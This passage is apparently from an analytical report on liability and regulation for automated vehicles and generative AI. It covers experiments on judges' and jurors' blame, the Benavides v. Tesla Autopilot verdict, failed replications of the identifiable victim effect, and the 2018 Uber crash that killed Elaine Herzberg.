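The judges treated Bonnie and the machine similarly, with no statistically significant difference on either measure. They were significantly more likely to put at least half the fault on Bonnie than on Brad, although the average shares for the three humans did not differ reliably. Rachlinski and Wistrich suspect that an old stereotype about women drivers explains this. If they are right, being a woman rather than a man increased the blame a driver received from these judges about as much as being a machine rather than a woman did. An experiment whose only human driver was called Brad would then have reported a considerably larger increase in blame for machines.

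### The same injury at two prices

The other 436 judges set damages. This time the pedestrian was a 31-year-old programmer in a crosswalk, and Yellow Cab accepted full liability. The two sides had already settled the medical bills and lost wages, so the judges only had to decide how much to award for pain and suffering from a stiff neck, sometimes debilitating headaches, and a left hand that went numb after a few hours at a keyboard.

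| | Self-driving taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who gave a figure | 172 of 215 | 167 of 221 |
| Mean award | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 9 | 21 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 23 | 15 |

This is better evidence of bias than the study of fault. Compensatory damages should depend on how badly the victim is hurt, and both groups read the same description of the injury. A judge who thinks machines ought to avoid more accidents has a reason to assign a machine more fault, but no reason to award more for a numb hand, especially once the company has admitted liability.

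The result is still fragile. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, and many of them noted that they had too little information. The proportion who gave no figure was similar in the two groups, which makes a distortion less likely but does not rule it out. A few very large awards pull up both means, and the median award was the same whoever was driving. The difference in zero awards is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but the difference in awards of $1 million or more is not (*p* = 0.23).

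To limit the influence of the largest awards, the researchers compared the fourth roots of the awards, and the gap remained (*p* = 0.007). They chose the fourth root after trying several others to see which brought the data closest to a bell curve. This is defensible, but it means they chose the scale after looking at the awards.

Rachlinski and Wistrich also offer explanations that involve less prejudice. Human drivers often brake just before impact, so judges may have pictured the self-driving taxi hitting the man at a higher speed and hurting him more than the text described. Or they may have raised the compensation to punish the company, because the case gave them no other way to do so. Mock jurors in other experiments have done this. If judges did too, the higher awards in the damages study reflect the same extra blame found in the fault study, and the two results are not independent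 signs of bias. The researchers still conclude that the judges were biased against automated vehicles.

Most of the difference came from Republican judges. The 86 judges who identified as Republicans awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one. The 135 Democrats awarded an average of $430,000 and $409,000. These averages are unsteady because the groups were small and the awards were skewed, although the interaction between party and type of driver was statistically significant. The Republican administration in Washington has loosened the federal crash-reporting rules, whereas Republican officials should be the stricter regulators of automated vehicles if reactions like these carried directly into policy.

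The mean awards give a rough idea of what this bias would cost a robotaxi company. The mean award was about 1.29 times as high (330/256) when a machine caused the injury as when a human caused the same injury. An automated fleet would therefore need to cause about 22% fewer such injuries than a human-driven fleet to owe the same total for pain and suffering. With anything near the 85% reduction that industry reviews report, it would owe much less, even if judges were as harsh as these.

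### Mock jurors and generative AI

No court can order an AI system to pay, so blame for harm done by generative AI, which writes text or code and imitates voices, has to fall on someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who gets that blame in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, an experiment whose design they registered in advance. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of business data.

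The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI system (its deployer), the person who used it, and the system itself. Then they learned that the system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault in law, and divided the fault again among the remaining three. Finally, they learned the legal rules that turn percentages of fault into money, and divided the fault once more with a calculator that showed what each party would pay or receive.

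Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system at least once. Participants blamed it more often when the company had contributed to the harm, in about 40% of judgments on the manuscript and 37% on the deleted data, compared with 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the weight-loss plan. How much participants tended to see everyday AI systems as having plans or feelings barely predicted whether they blamed the system. Some participants thought the system acted on its own. One assigned it 65% of the fault for the deleted data and assigned the company none, reasoning that the company had not been directly involved.

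Three participants in the manuscript case first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then reassigned the system's 15% in different ways. The dollar amounts below show what each party would pay toward a $100,000 loss under each participant's answer, if each party paid only for its own share.

| Reassignment of the AI system's 15% | Victim | Company | User | Victim receives from the company | Victim receives in total |
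|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| In proportion to existing shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| More to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The total assumes that the user can pay. If the user has no money, the victim gets only what the company owes.

Fault assigned to the machine often did not lead to compensation for the victim. Participants gave the AI system some fault in 97 usable judgments. In 71 of these (73%), some of that fault later went to the victim, the user or both, and in 40 the victim's share rose. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". The 73% figure assumes that the company should have absorbed all of the AI system's fault. Leakage occurred in only 26 of 95 judgments (27%) when measured against a proportional split, which courts commonly use when one wrongdoer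 can't pay.

The experiment can't show whether blame asymmetry extends beyond cars, because no participant judged the same harm caused by a human. Its results suggest a difference between the two industries. In the taxi experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, participants blamed the operator far more when the car drove itself. With generative AI, a user has usually typed the request that led to the harm, and that user can draw blame away from the company, as the human did in Awad's shared-control cars. This may matter in suits over chatbot deaths, where the user is often also the victim.

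Outside driving, relying on a machine can protect a person from liability. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a mock-jury study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer in which jurors were less likely to hold a doctor liable for a decision that agreed with an algorithm.

The last stage of Nguyen's experiment bears on sympathy for victims. Some participants learned of a rule under which compensation changes sharply at a threshold, for example that a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing. A juror who wants the victim paid can get around that rule by finding 49%. One participant did so, repeating the earlier explanation almost word for word. But only 10 of 258 judgments under such rules crossed a threshold, and one of those went against the victim. In the groups that learned of no such rule, 3 of 131 judgments crossed the same thresholds. A pooled analysis put the shift in the victim's favor at 3.9 percentage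 points, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 7.6. The victims and the money were invented, but most participants did not change their findings even with the victim's loss on the screen.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on near Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was legally responsible for watching the road. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road, and was traveling at 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

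The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes evidence against both McGee and Tesla. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, and that he knew stopping was his job. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, and did not brake or warn McGee about them. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on anywhere.

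Tesla's records also showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention. Each lockout lasted only until the driver put the car in park and back into drive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

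The jury assigned more of the fault to the human driver than to Tesla, which fits Awad's findings on shared-control cars. But the total award does little to support the fear that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers. Tesla bore a third of the fault, yet with punitive damages it owes about $243 million, nearly twice the victims' entire assessed loss.

It is hard to tell whether this was a reaction to a machine. The jurors also heard about Tesla's own conduct, including its marketing and the weak lockouts, and there is no comparable trial in which, for example, a human passenger promised to watch the road and didn't. In another fatal Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court refused in 2025 to allow punitive damages, partly because Tesla had met industry standards and warned drivers repeatedly.

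Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the *Benavides* verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

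Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and part of the appeal is about which compensatory figure to use. If it is Tesla's own share of $42.6 million, the cap is about $128 million and the punitive award exceeds it. If it is the full $129 million, which Judge Bloom used, the cap is about $387 million and the award is within it.

### Liability as a form of strictness

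The threat of damages can change a product much as a rule would. Suppose a better driver-monitoring camera prevented one crash like McGee's for every million cars sold. It would save Tesla about $43 per car in the compensatory damages it owes for such a crash, or $243 with punitive damages included. A company that expects verdicts of that size will install any camera that costs less than $243 per car, even if no agency requires one.

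In *Benavides* the jury acted where federal regulators had not. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't issue binding rules, recommended that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention better. NHTSA did not require this. It later concluded that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive and that its name was misleading. Tesla then carried out a voluntary recall, but drivers could still use the system on unsuitable roads.

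The plaintiffs accused Tesla of leaving out a geographic limit on where Autopilot works, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The safety board had asked for most of these features. The punitive award is nearly double the federal maximum civil penalty of $105 million for a related series of safety violations.

That comparison comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which four business groups filed in support of Tesla. They argue that engineers and safety regulators should oversee product design, because jurors judge a 2019 car by what has become normal since. They also object that Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance, and they call such verdicts an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs answered the charge of hindsight by noting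 that by 2019 General Motors already sold Super Cruise, a system that drivers could not use outside its intended conditions.

Rachlinski and Wistrich share the worry about innovation. If judges award higher damages for a machine's crash than for a human's, a machine that is somewhat safer may still cost more to run, and people will keep dying in ordinary cars. Legislators can write the same difference into law, as Germany did when it legalized automated vehicles and doubled its maximum liability for deaths and injuries. But courts don't always treat new technology harshly. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite the broad immunity that American courts have given social media companies for what their users post.

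Generative AI falls between these precedents. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American jurisdiction has made AI companies strictly liable, meaning liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The European Union's new product liability rules impose strict liability for AI products released from December 9, 2026. Nguyen's team proposes that careless deployers and users of generative AI be jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole award from whichever can pay.

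Liability is less predictable than a permit as a way of being strict with companies. A state can suspend a permit before anyone is hurt, but an injured person or a grieving family has to bring a damages suit, and the company can often end it by paying. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), reports that Tesla settled two more fatal cases before trial in 2026. One involved a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck in California, and the terms of that settlement are confidential. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

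## The identifiable victim effect and the attempts to replicate it

The jurors in *Benavides* knew the names and ages of the two people the Tesla hit. The evidence that such details increase concern for a victim comes mostly from experiments on charity. Several experiments much larger than the original ones have found no identifiable victim effect, but some researchers still treat it as settled. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a paper on language models, calls it "one of the most robust findings" in moral psychology and behavioral economics.

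### Four comparisons under one name

Schelling's six-year-old girl differs from his hospital patients in several ways at once, and experiments on the identifiable victim effect haven't all tested the same difference. Researchers have compared:

- a determined victim, whom someone has already picked out, with an undetermined one, whom someone will pick later (the helper may learn nothing about either);
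- a vivid victim, who has a name, a photograph or a story, with a bare description or a statistic;
- one victim with many;
- a victim who has already come to harm with one who is still at risk.

The pedestrian in a robotaxi crash is a determined victim who is already hurt, usually alone and often vivid, whereas the people a suspension would protect are undetermined, numerous, hard to picture and only at risk. Whichever of these differences drives the identifiable victim effect, it should increase concern for the pedestrian rather than for the people the suspension would protect.

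In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tried to find out which differences matter. They gave 127 people, mostly students, pairs of situations with the same number of lives at stake. Eighty-six of the participants rated each situation separately for how much attention it deserved compared with other risks the government handles.

| Possible cause | Situation that should rate higher | Situation that should rate lower | Rated as predicted | Rated the other way | Rated equal |
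|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | A young secretary, hurt in a crash on the way to see her parents | An unnamed person hurt in the same crash | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt | Ten expected deaths from an allergy to yogurt | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Share of the group saved | Saving all 25 people who die each year at one highway interchange | Saving 25 of the 50,000 who die each year on US roads | 44 | 13 | 29 |
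| Timing | Someone already exposed to a deadly pesticide | Someone about to be exposed | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Vividness made no reliable difference. On timing, more people favored prevention than rescue, the opposite of what the effect requires. The other 41 participants saw each pair side by side and chose between them, which tested whether people would keep a preference once they noticed it. The preference for preventing certain deaths nearly disappeared (11 against 8), but the preference for saving a large share of a group remained (21 against 3).

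A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, produced a similar pattern. Participants rated a plan for barriers and a pedestrian overpass at an intersection where cars killed two pedestrians a year. Some read that these were 2 of the 4 people who died at that intersection, and others that they were 2 of the 1,700 who died on Pennsylvania's roads. Participants who read the "2 of 4" version gave the plan higher priority, by about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale, although the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. In another story, a photograph of an earthquake survivor trapped in a parking garage did not increase support for closing a freeway to protect the survivor.

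Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the whole effect might come from the share of the group saved. A named victim is a group of one, so rescuing that person saves 100% of the group.

This explanation could apply to robotaxis even when no victim is named. Suppose a fleet would kill five people a year and a new rule would prevent all five deaths. The rule eliminates the whole problem if these are counted as robotaxi deaths, but prevents only five of nearly 40,000 deaths if they are counted as road deaths. Huang's Dutch respondents similarly gave less weight to a death from a software fault when such deaths were already common. Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that a regulator should follow this preference, because almost any death belongs to both a small group and a large one. They also concede that their participants may have had a sensible reason for it, since a program that saves 25 people out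 of 25 sounds more effective than one that saves 25 out of 50,000.

The airport study also tested all the differences together. Participants imagined running a hospital that refused an expensive treatment with a 0.1% chance of saving a child with lead poisoning, or that refused to screen a community with a 0.1% chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal level of lead. In both versions, a child died. Participants said they would feel about 0.8 points more responsible, on a seven-point scale, for the child who had already been in the hospital. An official who declines to restrict robotaxis resembles the administrator who refused the screening, because the people at risk are not yet known. If officials feel the same way as the participants, they should feel less pressure to prevent crashes than to help someone already hurt.

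### The experiments behind the effect

Describing a victim gives the audience something to like or dislike, such as the victim's age or looks. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this by varying only whether the victim had already been chosen.

In their laboratory study, 76 students each began with $10 in paper tokens. Half then drew a card that made them give the tokens back. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, whose number they drew. Neither student learned who the other was. Some drew the number just before deciding how much to give, and others just after. Students gave an average of $3.42 when they had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they had not (*p* = 0.02). The researchers assigned whole sessions, not individual students, to one version or the other, so anything unusual about a session could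 have affected several gifts at once.

They then tested the effect with a real charity. At Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centers and other public places, 234 people earned $5 for an unrelated survey and read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for families in need. The letter described four families and said either that Habitat had already chosen which one would get the next house or that it would choose later. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when Habitat had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not (*p* = 0.05).

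The best-known demonstration used a much less subtle contrast. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for a survey and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Half read facts about hunger in Africa, and half saw a photograph of a little girl and read a short description of her. Those who saw the girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read the facts gave $1.17.

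Half of each group had first read a short lesson about the effect, which contrasted a child who fell down a Texas well with the thousands of children who would die in car accidents that year. After the lesson, gifts for the girl fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics barely changed, at $1.26. The researchers concluded that careful thought reduces sympathy for one person without creating sympathy for many. If that holds for officials, an agency that analyzes crash statistics before deciding should show less of the effect than newspaper readers do.

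The researchers attributed the effect to emotion, but their first experiment only partially supported this. People who saw the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. But feelings and gifts were more strongly correlated among those who saw the girl without the lesson (0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39).

Kogut and Ritov added the comparison between one victim and many in 2005. They asked Israeli students how much they would give toward an expensive drug to save either one sick child or eight. Some students learned the children's names and ages and saw their pictures. These details increased the amount students would give for a single child, but not for the group.

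### Larger samples and smaller effects

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 comparisons from 13 articles in a meta-analysis, a statistical average of earlier results. The correlation between identifying victims and helping them was *r* = 0.05, which corresponds to Cohen's *d* of about 0.1. Individual gifts in the Habitat study had a standard deviation of about $2.30, so an effect of this size would have increased the average gift by 23 cents, compared with the actual difference of 60 cents.

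Even that small average may be too high. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, so a collection of published studies can show an effect that doesn't exist. Lee and Feeley checked a plot of their results for this problem and saw little sign of it. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed the same collection with newer methods and found moderate evidence of publication bias. Their corrected estimate was *r* = 0.002, or about a penny per gift on the Habitat scale. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* that the three studies best able to detect a small effect found almost none. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

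Maier's team also repeated the experiment with the little girl and the statistics, this time online, and the effect again failed to replicate. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, identifying the victim explained between 0% and 0.3% of the variation in donations.

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with Americans. Of the 2,003 people who completed it, 1,835 met the inclusion conditions set in advance. The original had just over 100 participants, who were students. Participants in the replication read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and pictures, and stated how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details affected the amount offered, separately or together. Participants who read that the children were Russian offered less.

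Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, had already criticized the materials in the study of the little girl. Only her appeal had a photograph, told a story and explained how a gift would help, while the statistical appeal listed facts and covered adults as well as children. Any of these differences could have increased donations. Hart's team wrote two appeals with the same wording, except that one named a child, Rokia, and the other referred to girls across Kenya. Each version came with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. Among 1,085 Americans, neither the text nor the image significantly affected feelings or donations.

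### Replies to the failed replications

One reply is that hypothetical donations cost nothing, so people who would be moved to give real money have no chance to show it. This is a fair objection to Maier's replication, because the original participants held five real dollar bills. It is a weaker objection to Majumder's, which repeated an experiment by Kogut and Ritov that also used hypothetical donations.

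Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, tested the effect with real money. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results. Participants could keep 60 pence while a poor child received 10, or keep 50 pence while the child received 50. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned each participant one real child from a charity, either before or after the choice. Among roughly 600 people who knew what the child would receive, 93% chose the generous option when the child had already been assigned and 92% when the child had not. The sample was large enough to detect an effect less than half the size of the one in the 2003 laboratory study. In the second experiment, some participants saw the child's name, age, nationality and photograph, and again they were no more generous.

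However, generosity cost so little and was so common that identification had little room to increase it. Other participants in Vu's experiment could avoid finding out what the child would receive, and many did, so far fewer chose generously. Of those whose choice could cost the child money, 65% chose generously when the child was determined, compared with 56% or 59% when the child was not (the paper gives both figures). This difference was close to significant in an exploratory test (*p* = 0.061). A small effect of determination may therefore exist where people are less generous, but this is much weaker evidence than the original experiments seemed to provide.

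Majumder's replication had a similar problem. Kogut and Ritov let students offer any amount, while Majumder's American participants had to choose a whole number of dollars from zero to five. They offered about $3 on average and many chose the maximum, which could have hidden a difference. Still, the scale was sensitive enough to detect lower offers for Russian children. The researchers had also slightly distorted the children's pictures to protect their identities.

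The effect might also exist only under particular conditions. In Lee and Feeley's analysis, it was larger for a single identified victim (*r* = 0.10) and slightly negative for identified groups. They suggested that the effect appears mainly for one photographed child in poverty who bears no responsibility for the situation. But Vu's second experiment and Hart's second study both used photographs of a single poor child, and neither showed the effect. A robotaxi victim might not meet these conditions anyway, because the victim may be an adult whom some people partly blame for the crash.

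Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has done little to restore confidence in the effect. In July 2026, Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam published a working paper on which findings about charitable giving replicate. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that about 60% of replications in charitable giving research agreed with the original study, and that the identifiable victim effect failed to replicate in field experiments and a registered report. A related technique, asking donors how much they would give to help one person before they decide how many to help, did replicate.

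*Compassion for all* reports that campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe raised more money when the group of victims appeared larger, which contradicts the idea that people give more to one victim than to many. But visitors to GoFundMe see many campaigns at once. Meier (2025), in *The Compassion Fade Effect*, notes that in earlier laboratory studies people preferred larger groups when they compared requests, and smaller groups when they saw only one. Someone who reads about a single robotaxi crash is in the second situation, so the GoFundMe result may not apply. Campaigns also differ in ways that researchers can't fully control.

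Emotion still appears to matter for giving. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026), in *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism*, combined results from 124 papers and found a correlation of 0.25 between empathy and giving. This correlation alone doesn't support the identifiable victim effect, which also requires a name or photograph to create empathy. In Majumder's experiment, people who felt more distress and sympathy offered more money, but participants felt no more distress or sympathy for a named and pictured child than for an anonymous one.

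### Donations and support for policy

Support for a rule may not follow the same pattern as donations. Hart and colleagues found that in earlier studies, support for policies tended to be higher when victims were presented as a group than when a single victim was presented.

In experiments by Iyengar, Americans supported welfare programs more after seeing information about poverty across the country than after seeing a story about one poor person. In a separate study, Hart gave people a news story about the danger of climate change to either one polar bear or many. Those who read about many bears supported climate policies more but were no more willing to change their own habits, for example by installing efficient lighting.

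A story about one person may reduce support for a policy because it can lead the audience to ask what that person did wrong. Hart and colleagues cite donation studies in which focusing on an individual could lead people to hold them responsible. The same could happen with a crash. The judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's study of fault read that a jaywalking woman had glanced at her phone, and they assigned her about half the responsibility. People can learn facts like these from a detailed news story but not from a crash rate.

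Hart's team tested whether showing people a single victim increased their donations but reduced their support for policy, measuring both in the same people. In their first study, 924 Americans read an appeal for poor single mothers that featured one woman, five women, statistics about millions, or both the statistics and one woman. They then rated three possible bills on emergency aid, job training and cuts to a nutrition program. The type of appeal explained only about 0.2% of the variation in support for these bills. The study with Rokia also measured views on government aid and found no significant difference there either.

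The mothers' country mattered far more. Whether participants read about mothers in the United States or in Kenya explained about 16% of the variation in policy support. Part of the reason must be that the bills differed too, since spending federal money on Americans is a different policy from spending it on Kenyans. Even so, a regulator may hear more demands for action after a local crash with an anonymous victim than after a distant crash with a well-known one.

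Hart's studies were large enough to reliably detect a correlation of 0.11, but not one of 0.05. They also concerned aid to people in poverty, where no company had caused the harm or faced restrictions. People might react differently to a dangerous product. Jenni and Loewenstein's questions about road safety are closer to that case, and there a vivid victim did not strengthen people's responses.

Together, these results give little support to the prediction that identified victims increase demand for rules. The older policy experiments suggest that they reduce it, and the newer ones showed no difference.

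### An identifiable company

A robotaxi crash also identifies the company responsible. In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) found that people punish an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an equivalent unidentified one, even when identifying the person reveals nothing meaningful about them. Anger appeared to account for the difference. They proposed that identification strengthens any emotional reaction, whether sympathy for a victim or anger at an offender.

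This finding fits regulation better than the identifiable victim effect does, because suspending a permit affects the company that caused the crash but not the person in the hospital. Anger could also explain why regulators act after an incident without injuries, such as the one at the construction closure, because people can be angry with Waymo even when there is no victim to feel sorry for. Stojilović's participants blamed the taxi company about twice as much when the car drove itself, which suggests they had a clear target for their anger.

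Human drivers are identifiable too, but courts punish them one at a time, which leaves the rules for other drivers unchanged. A robotaxi company operates its whole fleet in a state under the same permit, so punishing the company also restricts the technology. A mild preference for punishing identified wrongdoers could therefore produce strict treatment of automated vehicles, even if people were no angrier at machines than at human drivers.

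But the evidence for this preference is thin. Small and Loewenstein based their account on the idea that identification also increases generosity, and Vu's much larger experiment did not confirm that. Later research on offenders has had mixed results. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, a plan for a new study, lists several papers in which identification helped the offender and others in which it hurt the offender. Its hypothesis is that the result depends on whether the person punishing was involved in the original offense. This matters for robotaxis because most voters only read about a crash, while an injured pedestrian or a delayed fire crew has a direct grievance. A person who wrongs another player in a laboratory experiment is also quite different from a company owned by Alphabet.

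One way to test the idea is to see which companies officials restrict after an incident. If anger at an identified wrongdoer drives regulation, they would restrict only the company involved, whereas if they are responding to a danger that all automated vehicles share, they would restrict the whole industry. California's freeway ban applied to Waymo's permit, which fits the first pattern, but the legal explanation predicts the same thing because a permit restriction binds only the permit holder. Washington's rules apply to every company, so punishment of a particular wrongdoer can't explain them.

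Frontier AI developers are also few, and some are household names, so being identifiable is not enough to attract strict rules. The experiment on punishment concerned people who had already done something wrong, but no developer has yet caused a frontier catastrophe it could be punished for.

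## Two crashes and what regulators did: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

American regulators responded more harshly to a crash that injured an unnamed woman than to one that killed a woman whose name became widely known. This is the opposite of what we would expect if identifying the victim made regulators stricter. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, and newspapers around the world printed her name. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change its rules. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. She survived, and the authorities did not release her name. California withdrew Cruise's permission to run cars without a driver, and the company's robotaxi service there never reopened.

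Two cases can't isolate a single cause of the regulators' actions, because the states, years and companies differ too. But official documents record what regulators knew on a given day and what reasons they gave, which rules out some explanations.

### How the Uber vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at about 10 p.m., well away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was coming toward her. Rafaela Vasquez, a paid operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The fullest account of the crash is the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It draws on the system's records, which show how the software classified Herzberg from moment to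 moment.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, because she was not in the car's path; speed 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary, then as traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between the same two predictions |
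| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognized an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez took the steering wheel; speed 39 mph |

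The sensors worked, and first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away. But each time the software changed her category, it discarded her previous positions, which showed that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

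Uber deliberately programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

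Removing the pause alone would have helped little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 meters from Herzberg when it recognized the emergency. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the same maximum braking but the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. The car could have missed her only if the software had predicted her path earlier. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

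The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The car's emergency braking prevented a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

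Vasquez looked down toward the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said that the show was on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving slowly toward the spot could see a colleague, standing in for Herzberg, from 637 feet away.

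Uber had made such inattention more likely. It put two people in each test vehicle until the fall of 2017, when it cut this to one so that it could run more vehicles. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and fired nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

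### Eight days in Arizona

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had courted the industry. When Uber refused to get the test permits that California required in 2016, he welcomed its cars and declared Arizona "open for business". In March 2017 an Uber test vehicle collided with another car in Tempe and landed on its side. Nobody was seriously hurt, the other driver was cited, and Ducey kept his open-door policy.

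Uber stopped testing everywhere the day after Herzberg died. On Wednesday, March 21, the Tempe police released video from the car. The following Sunday, the *New York Times* reported that Uber had been struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between human interventions. Ducey suspended Uber's testing on Monday, March 26, eight days after the crash.

In his letter, quoted by the Arizona Daily Star, Ducey called the video "disturbing and alarming" and the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. His press aide said the death was not the only reason, and that Uber's whole testing program needed a review. In tweets published by KJZZ (2018), Ducey wrote that the video had personally disturbed him and that Arizona would "continue to encourage innovation".

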